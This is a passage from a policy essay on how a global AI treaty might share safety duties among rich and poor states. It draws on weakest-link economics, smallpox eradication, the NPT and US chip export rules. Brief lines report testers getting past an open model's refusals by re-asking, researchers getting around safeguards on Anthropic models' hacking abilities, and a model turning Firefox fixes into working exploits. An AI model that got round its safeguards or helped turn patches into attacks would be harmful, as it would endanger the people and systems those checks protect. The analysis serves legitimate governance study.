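Exempting a poor country from core safety duties can save its government some money but leave every other country less safe, including other poor ones. Suppose a treaty requires governments to license frontier training and protect model weights, but exempts poor countries for ten years. A company rents a data centre in an exempt country, trains a model that is good at breaking into computers, and keeps the weights on a badly protected server. Thieves who copy the weights can use them to attack a hospital in Sweden or Peru as easily as if they had stolen the model in California.

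*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". Zeng and colleagues made the same point with their barrel analogy. In May 2026, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times also warned that gaps in one country's rules may endanger the whole world. The commentary does not bind the Chinese government, but other states could quote it if China ever asked for lighter safety duties as a developing country.

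Exempting some states also makes it harder to verify that the others comply. If one country does not have to register its AI chips, a smuggler can order chips for a company there and then ship them to a secret project elsewhere. Developers may also move risky work to the exempt country, as shipowners have registered their ships in countries with lenient rules.

Timing is another argument for a common starting date. A ban on unlicensed frontier training would have little effect on Malawi today, but it would be much harder for the country to accept in ten years if by then a local company had investors, employees and allies in parliament.

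Poor countries also have a lot to lose from other states' exemptions. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that very capable AI would hit many of these countries especially hard because they have weak institutions, recurring armed conflicts and economies that depend on cheap labour. The risks they discuss include developers losing control of such systems, with effects as bad as human extinction. A government worried about these risks has a selfish reason to want strict rules in neighbouring countries, but it will struggle to get them if it demands an exemption for itself.

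### Total effort, weakest effort and a single actor

The argument relies on a distinction from economics. A public good is something that people can enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that its amount is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. The smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets under the weakest-link rule, and the largest does under the best-shot rule. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, applies a similar division to global problems, using the terms aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts.

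| Rule | Amount available to all | Example | If a small state does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Others can make up for it |
| Weakest link | The smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Eradicating a disease | The whole effort fails |
| Best shot | The largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Deflecting an asteroid | It makes no difference |

Climate treaties can excuse small and poor emitters because warming depends on total emissions. Supporters of uniform duties say that AI safety is more like disease control, where one state's weak safeguards can endanger others.

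Hirshleifer also found that states or people provide too little of a public good under all three rules, but that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that shirks lowers the result for itself too, so it cannot benefit from the others' work without doing its share. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with players who contributed one after the other, and the results strongly supported it.

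This is somewhat encouraging for a treaty with uniform duties. But a government that relaxes its AI rules may gain investment and tax revenue while other countries bear most of the damage from an accident, so the theory probably overstates how willingly governments would comply.

Different parts of AI safety depend on countries' efforts in different ways. Research on testing is closer to a best-shot good, because one excellent institute can invent a method that every country then uses. The danger is often a single-actor risk, meaning that one state or company can cause it alone. If only two countries have developers that could cause a catastrophe, the world depends on the care those two take, but if fifty countries have them, it depends on all fifty, and the most careless may matter more than the rest together. The danger then becomes a weakest-link risk, and the case for uniform duties is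 much stronger.

### What it took to eradicate smallpox

Smallpox killed between 300 and 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. Eradicating it was a weakest-link problem because travellers could bring the virus back from any country that still had it, so countries without it had to keep vaccinating. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. According to a case study from the Center for Global Development, the United States has since saved the equivalent of its total contributions every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it. Much of that saving depended on eliminating the virus in the last infected country.

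*Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a situation in which eradicating a disease would benefit the world as a whole but would not be worth the cost to the one country that still has it. Other governments then have to offer that country a reward or threaten it with a penalty. Ethiopia was one of the last countries with smallpox, and famine was a much bigger problem there than the mild form of the disease circulating at the time, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. Ethiopia's priorities were reasonable, but exempting it from eradication would have let the virus survive and left every country at risk.

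Some countries also lacked the means to eliminate smallpox by themselves, so success depended on help from others, as Barrett points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007). International donors gave $98 million, while the countries where smallpox was endemic, many of them poor, spent $200 million.

The help also included expertise. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of the campaign's lessons for malaria, lists poor and unstable vaccines among the early difficulties. The solutions it lists include quality standards and reference laboratories. A reference laboratory could check vaccine for a country that had no good laboratory, so that country did not need a lower standard. In the same way, foreign institutes could test AI models for governments that have no testers.

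The campaign still nearly failed. Barrett puts the benefits at more than 400 times the costs, yet the organisers had trouble raising money. Global Policy attributes this to donors who each hoped another would pay, and to the lack of a lobby for eradication in rich countries. The WHO team that led the campaign recalled that even in its last years resources "barely sufficed to maintain momentum". If donors hesitated to fund a campaign with such high returns, an AI treaty should not rely on voluntary donations to secure the least protected laboratories.

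The AI problem is harder than eradicating smallpox in two ways. No government wanted smallpox on its territory, whereas many want powerful AI models. Countries could also stop vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated, but a developer has to protect dangerous weights for as long as they exist.

### How far stricter rules for two states would go

A simple calculation shows when it is enough to put heavier duties on a few states. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose that 20 states could each have a catastrophic lapse, and that a lapse in one does not affect the chance of a lapse in another. If p₁ is the first state's yearly chance, p₂ the second's, and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

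P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₀)

| Illustrative case | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All 20 states at 1% | 18.2% |
| Two states cut to 0.1%, 18 still at 1% | 16.7% |
| All 20 states cut to 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 19 states cut to 0.1%, one exempt state at 1% | 2.9% |
| Two states at 1%, 18 at 0.01% | 2.2% |
| The same two cut to 0.1%, 18 still at 0.01% | 0.4% |

When all 20 states are equally dangerous, strict rules for two of them achieve very little. Even if those two became perfectly safe, the chance of harm would still be 16.5 per cent. The same rules remove more than four fifths of the danger when it comes mainly from those two states. Heavier duties for a few states are therefore enough while capability is concentrated, but stop being enough as it spreads.

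The table also shows the effect of an exemption. If 19 states reduce their risk to 0.1 per cent and the twentieth does not, that state accounts for about a third of the remaining risk. This differs slightly from Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, under which only the worst state would count, because every state in the calculation adds some risk, though a careless one adds far more than the others.

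The other states also matter more once the leading states have reduced their risk. After the cut in the last row, nearly half of the remaining 0.4 per cent comes from the 18 states that looked negligible before. Governments that wanted to reduce the risk further would have to turn to those states. They might well want to, because yearly chances accumulate. At 2.2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 20 per cent, and at 0.4 per cent it is about 4 per cent.

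Lapses may not be independent. If 20 laboratories used the same flawed security software, attackers might break into all of them or none. In the extreme case, where all 20 states always fail together, the yearly chance of at least one lapse would be 1 per cent instead of 18.2 per cent, and the best remedy would be to fix the software. Competition has a different effect, since a government that relaxes its rules may lead others to relax theirs.

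### How quickly dangerous capabilities spread

The best evidence on how AI capabilities spread comes from models with open weights. Researchers take the best open model, find the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases.

In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put open models' average lag behind the frontier since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Its October 2025 figure was three months. The lag has been somewhat longer in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2,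 an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was similar in cyber skills to a closed model from February and in overall ability to one from December 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

These figures do not show that the gap is steadily closing, and the institutes use different tests. But even a constant lag of half a year means that a capability now found in a few guarded models will soon be available to anyone, unless developers stop publishing open models. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

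AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from exercises for a technically trained beginner to problems for an expert, and also had models attack simulated computer networks on their own. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real ones would be harder to attack.

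The safeguards on open models barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

Open models are also cheap to run. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' list prices. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

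Epoch AI gave a more worrying example in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, which a criminal group in almost any country could afford.

Although such models are cheap to use, few states can train them, and the strongest open models come from a small number of companies, most of them Chinese. Strict duties for the states that host these companies could still stop a dangerous model before release. After release, the danger may come from any country with a capable criminal group, and strict rules in China and the United States can no longer contain it. The 20-state calculation can therefore give different results for the same model before release, when the risk is concentrated, and after release, when it is widely spread.

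### How poorer states could matter

Abungu and colleagues examine how countries outside the usual centres of AI could contribute to a catastrophe. They wrote in 2023, when most research on the subject considered only the United States, China and Europe. They identify four technical routes:

- **Supercomputers.** India had built 18 under a national programme, and the fastest ranked 75th in the world.
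- **Rented data centres.** Of the tens of thousands of data centres in the world, only about 325 to 1,400 were large enough to house an AI supercomputer. Several were probably in poorer countries, and Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of capacity in India.
- **Human feedback.** Developers pay people to rate a model's answers and use the ratings to train it. Some poorer countries are attractive places to hire them.
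- **Altered open models.** A local group can take a published model and train it further, which may make it more dangerous.

The evidence is much better for India or Singapore than for Malawi. The 10-megawatt size that Abungu and colleagues use for a large data centre has also become less informative as training has grown. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than 20 times as much computing to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, though it calls the Grok figure speculative. Few countries could host training on that scale, but many more could host the work of altering an open model, which takes far less computing.

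The human feedback route seems the least important for a treaty. A government could forbid local firms to work for unlicensed developers, but the developers could hire people elsewhere, and an inspector would struggle to tell which ratings went into which model.

Abungu and colleagues also discuss how the arguments poorer countries adopt could influence a treaty. In climate talks, many of these countries argued that shifting away from fossil fuels would slow their growth. If governments came to believe that their countries could not develop without their own highly capable AI, more would try to build it. Uniform limits that came without access to existing models could encourage that belief, especially among governments that already see AI mainly as a development issue.

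### A draft treaty with common limits

The most detailed proposal for common limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

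Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count chips in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Rule for every member state |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
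| Research that advances superintelligence or weakens verification | Forbidden |

Some proponents of a halt want every country to join because a partial one would only give others time to catch up. By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the Americans about six months after the United States stopped alone, and if China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

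Under the treaty, a state like Kenya would have to find and register large groups of chips, admit inspectors and stop smugglers, as well as promise not to build superintelligence. A university with 20 H100s would have to put them in a monitored building or split them up. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some ordinary research groups. A Kenyan company could keep using existing models but could not train a new one as large as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

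Scher and colleagues suggest that, in return, members could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused to join could face economic sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The limits would be the same for every state, but states would start from very different positions. American and Chinese companies already have models trained far above the ceiling, and a newcomer could not train its own. The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, with power to change the limits. Kenya could reasonably ask for a vote and guaranteed access to the best existing models. But the draft would also bar the United States and China from any further training above the ceiling, which makes it stricter on them than a system that reserves advanced AI for a few powers.

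Compute limits also weaken over time, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too, and checking on researchers through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks would be much harder than chip counts to carry out equally well in every country, particularly where critics of the government risk prison.

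Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today, and that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead. A government that thinks extinction unlikely will probably decide that this is too much to give up. It could still support milder uniform duties, such as the same tests before publication and the same protection for weights, without any ceiling on training.

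### The same prohibition with unequal help

Defenders of differentiation can accept the weakest-link argument and still say it supports their principle. Every country had to eliminate smallpox, but some needed foreign money and laboratories to do it. If an AI treaty forbids the same conduct everywhere and obliges rich states to help poor ones comply, the rich states have an extra duty. Under Rajamani's classification, the treaty would differentiate through assistance while keeping the main obligations and deadlines the same for every state.

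This reply is convincing, and it leaves the two positions closer than their names suggest. Supporters of identical safety rules can back a fund for poor countries, while those who favor common but differentiated responsibilities can oppose weaker security for them. They would still disagree about whether a poor state may delay its duties when the help does not arrive.

How the treaty applies a duty should depend on what the duty costs. A government can comply with a ban on unprotected frontier training by refusing permission for it, so the ban can take effect everywhere on the same day. An incident team or a testing centre needs trained staff every year, so the treaty should provide money for these duties from the start, through a fund like the ozone treaty's.

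The weakest-link argument also implies that help should go where it reduces risk most, which may not be in the poorest states. In the illustrative calculation, reducing one state's risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent does about ninety times as much good as removing the entire risk from a state at 0.01 per cent. A security fund should therefore spend more on a vulnerable new data centre in India than on computers in Malawi, even though Malawi is much poorer. The Group of 77 would have good reason to object if this were the only money on offer. A treaty could avoid the conflict by separating security grants from development aid, with grants distributed by risk and aid by need.

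## The view that a few states should keep advanced AI under special duties

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid dangerous training everywhere, including in the two countries that lead the field. Other proposals would let a few states, or one joint institution, continue working on advanced AI while everyone else abstains. This privilege-based differentiation allows some states to do what it forbids to the rest, unlike the burden-based differentiation in climate law, which gives some states heavier duties. The model for the privilege-based approach is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and some AI researchers have proposed an "NPT for AI".

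### The nuclear bargain

The treaty sorts its parties by a date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since. The main duties, in the text reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are these:

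- **Article I:** the five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to acquire them.
- **Article II:** the other states may not make or receive them.
- **Article III:** the other states must accept safeguards, a system of checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in peaceful use. No party may sell them such material or specialised equipment without those checks.
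- **Article IV:** all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others to develop it must do so.
- **Article VI:** all parties must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Their obligations were much more precise than those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. They had to start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring it into effect within another eighteen months. Article VI, which covers disarmament, sets no deadline or number of warheads, and Article III does not require the five to admit inspectors.

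One of the promised benefits also turned out to be worthless. Article V offered non-nuclear states cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals and harbours, but states later abandoned the idea. An AI treaty that promised access to one kind of product could become outdated in the same way.

### How the bargain differs from climate law

| Question | NPT | UN climate convention |
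|---|---|---|
| Who is bound more tightly? | States without nuclear weapons | Developed countries |
| What does the less tightly bound group give in return? | Peaceful technology, no transfer of weapons, and talks on disarmament | Emission inventories, climate programmes and cooperation |
| How can a state change group? | It cannot join the five without an amendment that all five approve; a nuclear-armed state can disarm and join as a non-nuclear one, as South Africa did in 1991 | The parties can amend the list of developed countries, with the consent of the country concerned |
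| What can the more tightly bound group withhold? | Its restraint: any party may leave on three months' notice | Money and technology |
| What can the less tightly bound group withhold? | Nuclear exports and disarmament | Cuts in its own emissions |

The two systems also give governments opposite incentives. Countries benefit from being classed as developing under a climate treaty, while a country that wants a powerful technology benefits from joining the privileged group. If negotiators announced that every state with a frontier developer by January 2030 would count as an AI power, India, France and the United Arab Emirates would have a reason to subsidise a large training run in 2029. The NPT's drafters avoided such a rush by choosing a cutoff date eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature.

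An AI treaty could let a few states continue training advanced AI and still require them to accept the strictest inspections of any party. It would have to require this, because most of the danger would then be in their laboratories. The NPT, by contrast, places few duties on the five states it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

### Why reserve frontier AI at all?

The main attraction is that something could go wrong in fewer places. In the illustrative case of 20 equally risky states, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from about 18 per cent to 2 per cent if 18 of them gave up frontier training, even if the other two became no more careful. Abstaining also costs a poor state little compared with guarding a frontier model.

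Belfield (2025), a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that it would be relatively easy to check that other states were abstaining from advanced AI, because inspectors could concentrate on the 5 to 10 companies able to afford frontier training. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips are about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a treaty could restrict them without affecting phones or cars.

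Fewer sites would also be easier to protect. When Belfield wrote his paper in 2024, no AI company had reached the third of the think tank RAND's five security levels, at which a developer can probably keep out criminal gangs. A government could guard one or two sites much better than that, though foreign intelligence agencies would know which sites to target.

Supporters also hope to end the race to build advanced AI. A laboratory has less reason to skip safety tests if its rivals may not lawfully train a competing model. This works best if only one project is permitted. If the United States and China were both allowed to continue, they would still race each other. The combined nuclear arsenal of the United States and the Soviet Union kept growing until the mid-1980s, long after the NPT had barred its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons.

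The states that abstained from developing advanced AI would have to receive a share of its benefits. This should be easier than sharing the benefits of nuclear energy, since telling one more country how to make a medicine designed with AI costs almost nothing, while building it a reactor costs billions.

### One joint project or a group of licensed states

The purest version of this view is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed a single laboratory as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can. Member states would make cloud companies block any other training run above a ceiling, and would refuse to sell AI chips to states that stayed out. The paper suggested a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, the same figure that Scher and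 colleagues later chose.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and build more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups and accept limits on the jobs they could take afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They expect members to benefit first from scientific discoveries, for instance in medicine.

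The plan formally privileges no state, because any state can join. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require broad membership of the ban and narrow membership of the research team. Kenya, for example, could then vote for the project and receive its medicines while having no scientists on the research team. They also concede that one institution may make slower progress on safety than many competing ones, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same institution and says it would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, though that would depend on how the members divided the votes.

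Belfield's "NPT for AI" is less exclusive. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states whose AI rules met the standards of a new international agency. A state that failed could reform its rules and apply again. He borrows the export condition in Article III of the NPT but leaves out the permanent cut-off date in Article IX. The supplier countries would have good leverage because AI chips go out of date within a few years, so buyers could not rely on a stockpile for long.

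Belfield's plan becomes more exclusive in its last stage, when the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together with private companies. The project would gradually absorb others and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks the international agency would probably also begin without China. He admits that critics could say the chip agreement divides states unfairly, as they say of the NPT, and that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. His whole approach assumes that better models will keep needing more compute.

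*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could organise the sharing. It would buy or develop models and work with local businesses and governments to distribute them to people whom the market serves badly. It could deliver what abstaining states are promised in the bargain, but it could equally exist without any state having to abstain.

### The American chip rule of 2025

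The nearest a government has come to sorting the whole world in this way was an export rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips and certain model weights anywhere in the world, and divided countries into three groups, as described in Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*:

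| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 19, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom | Few restrictions |
| Middle | All countries in neither other group | Limited quantities |
| Embargoed | 25, including China | None |

Tom's Hardware reported the limits for the middle group in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. A buyer could get up to 1,700 H100 chips without a licence. Beyond that, a country's ordinary buyers could import up to 50,000 between them, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington. An operator that met strict American security requirements could get up to 320,000.

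The rule offered more chips for better security, which resembles Belfield's proposal and might have made some data centres more secure. But the United States wrote the rule alone and could change the quotas whenever it liked. It did not promise the middle group any technology in return for restraint, or accept a limit on its own training. Governments in the middle group had no treaty under which to object to their ranking.

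The rule did not last long enough for anyone to tell whether it would work. In May 2025, the week companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Kharon, a firm that tracks sanctions, BIS said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS stopped enforcing the rule then but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The replacement drops the control on model weights. It requires a licence for chips going to data centres in any country that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, and for many sales to countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore.

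American officials have also considered the reverse of the NPT's bargain, in which the state without the technology pays the state that has it. Article IV of the treaty obliges states that have nuclear technology to help those without it. Under some recent licences, the Emirates had to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own, Tom's Hardware reports.

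In June 2026 the United States briefly reserved some AI models for its own citizens. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted "trusted partners" from the order for one model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic supplied it to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The danger may have justified a fast response, but a hospital in Ghana that relied on one of the models would have lost it overnight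 and had nobody to appeal to.

### What the NPT achieved

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, since many states also went without nuclear weapons because they were expensive or because the United States had promised to defend them. But the treaty let a government give them up with some assurance that its neighbours had done the same, and its inspections made that assurance more believable.

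India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they built their own weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. For nuclear weapons, four exceptions in more than half a century is a good record. Scher and colleagues argue that the same record would not be good enough for superintelligence, because a single state that built it could endanger everyone. For lesser dangers, such as models that help criminals break into computers, keeping the number of developers that low would be a considerable achievement.

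The five have not disarmed. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the Cold War peak of around 70,000, so the promise in Article VI was not entirely empty, but most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

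Many non-nuclear states lost patience and in 2017 negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party. Its supporters had in effect given up on letting a few states keep nuclear weapons and wanted the same ban for all. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind the states whose weapons worried its supporters.

The non-nuclear states had less leverage by then because the parties to the NPT had extended it indefinitely in 1995. The treaty's original term was 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Had they renewed it for ten years at a time, the non-nuclear states could have asked for progress on disarmament before each vote, at the risk of losing the treaty altogether. Countries that abstain from frontier AI should think hard before giving up a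 similar vote.

### The review conference of 2026

The parties review the treaty about every five years and last agreed on a final document in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The 2026 conference also failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). On 22 May, after four weeks in New York, conference president Do Hung Viet of Vietnam announced that he would not put the eight-page draft to the delegates because they did not agree on it. An important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer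 condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three failures came down to a single regional issue and argues that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. But the dispute over Iran was also about the treaty's bargain. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and many states wanted the conference to say so. Iran could answer that two states with nuclear weapons had bombed one without them. Delegates also disagreed about disarmament, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START was dropped from the draft before the conference ended.

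The treaty remains in force without a final document, and the delegates broadly supported it. But three failures in a row suggest the parties can no longer agree on what the privileged states owe. An AI treaty would need to specify those duties in its text, with dates and amounts, instead of leaving them to later conferences.

### Why AI is harder to reserve than nuclear weapons

Unlike a warhead, a model's weights can be stolen while the owner still has the original, and the thief can make as many copies as he likes. Capabilities also reach openly published models within months, so the privileged states would have to stop their own companies from publishing dangerous weights. The most useful article of the NPT to copy would be Article I, which forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to pass nuclear weapons to anyone.

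Membership is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons, because no event as clear and datable as a nuclear explosion marks a country's entry into frontier AI. Negotiators could use a compute ceiling instead, but each revision would change what the abstaining states had agreed to give up.

The NPT could treat nuclear power and nuclear weapons separately because a power station is not a weapon, even though some of the same technology can serve both. With AI, the civil and military product may be the same model. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can use the same skill to attack the hospital. A right to peaceful AI, modelled on Article IV, would therefore mean little if it excluded the best general models, but giving states access to their weights would undo the restriction.

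The privileged states could offer access over the internet instead. The owner would keep the weights, watch for misuse and cut off customers who caused trouble, which no reactor supplier can do so easily. Anthropic's shutdown shows the risk of relying on such access. A state that had given up its own models would need a binding guarantee of supply, and preferably more than one supplier, before it could run its health service on someone else's models.

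Companies hold most advanced AI capability, whereas the five nuclear powers own their warheads. Reserving frontier AI to the United States and China would in practice protect OpenAI and DeepSeek from competitors in every other country. Their shareholders would profit from a monopoly that other governments had helped create by agreeing not to develop frontier AI. A treaty could require cheap access or a share of the revenue, and the US and Chinese governments would have to force their companies to comply.

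### Would the other states abstain?

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place. Giving the privilege only to the United States and its allies would therefore leave the second-largest source of frontier models outside the treaty. Including China would meet that objection but raise another, because everyone else would then face two privileged rivals.

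Other governments are already uneasy about being left out. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that days earlier, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had called for mandatory testing, common standards and a possible UN body modelled on the IAEA. The signatories included Germany, Kenya and the Emirates, but not the United States or China. Their call for control over frontier AI was not an offer to give it up. India has long rejected the NPT as discriminatory and would probably say the same of an AI version with a closed list of states.

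An open licence, which any state could earn by passing the same security inspection as the United States and China, would be easier to defend. Few states would qualify at first, so there would still be fewer places to monitor. But more states could qualify later, and each new licence would reduce that advantage.

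## Whether a state's contribution to AI risk can be measured

The contribution ground gives heavier duties to the states that create more of the risk. It therefore requires a number for each state, or at least a ranking, that rival states will accept, whereas an open licence requires only a minimum standard. Climate researchers have been trying to measure each state's contribution to climate change since 1997, and greenhouse gases are much easier to count than dangers from AI.

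### Brazil's formula for sharing out warming

In the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, some governments wanted a "flat rate", under which every developed country would cut its emissions by the same percentage from 1990 levels. Brazil objected that this would penalise countries that had kept their emissions low before 1990, all the more because further cuts cost more in an economy that is already fairly clean. It proposed to divide the work by the warming each country had caused. The text that UNFCCC (1997), the climate convention's secretariat, circulated has four steps:

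1. Governments agree on a simple climate model that converts emissions into a rise in the average temperature at the Earth's surface.
2. They set a ceiling for the developed countries as a group. Emissions stay at the 1990 level until 2000, then fall steadily to 30 per cent below it by 2020.
3. The model gives the warming that this path avoids, compared with constant emissions.
4. Each country must deliver a part of the avoided warming equal to its part in causing the group's warming.

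As a formula:

Country's target = s × (R − C)

The required reduction is the difference between the warming that constant emissions would cause and the warming allowed under the ceiling. Each country's part of that reduction would match its share of responsibility, so a country that caused a fifth of the group's warming would have to deliver a fifth of the reduction. The share counts gas already in the air at the start of each period as well as new emissions, so early industrialisers would have to make larger reductions.

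Measuring warming instead of yearly emissions made a great difference to developing countries. Brazil calculated that developing countries' annual emissions would match those of developed countries by 2037, but that the warming they had caused would not match until 2147. In a later presentation to the UNFCCC, Brazil argued that responsibility should be based on the effect of emissions on temperature rather than on the emissions themselves.

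A country that exceeded its ceiling would pay $3.33 for each unit of excess into a fund for climate projects in developing countries. The fund would pay recipients in proportion to their contributions to warming, so large emitters such as Brazil would receive more than the poorest states. Brazil still described the proposal as neutral towards itself.

Governments did not adopt the formula at Kyoto, but the fund became the Clean Development Mechanism, which let developed countries count emission cuts they paid for in developing countries towards their own targets. Qaiyum, in *A Brazilian Proposal*, complains that industrialised countries perverted Brazil's idea to suit their needs.

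### How the shares move

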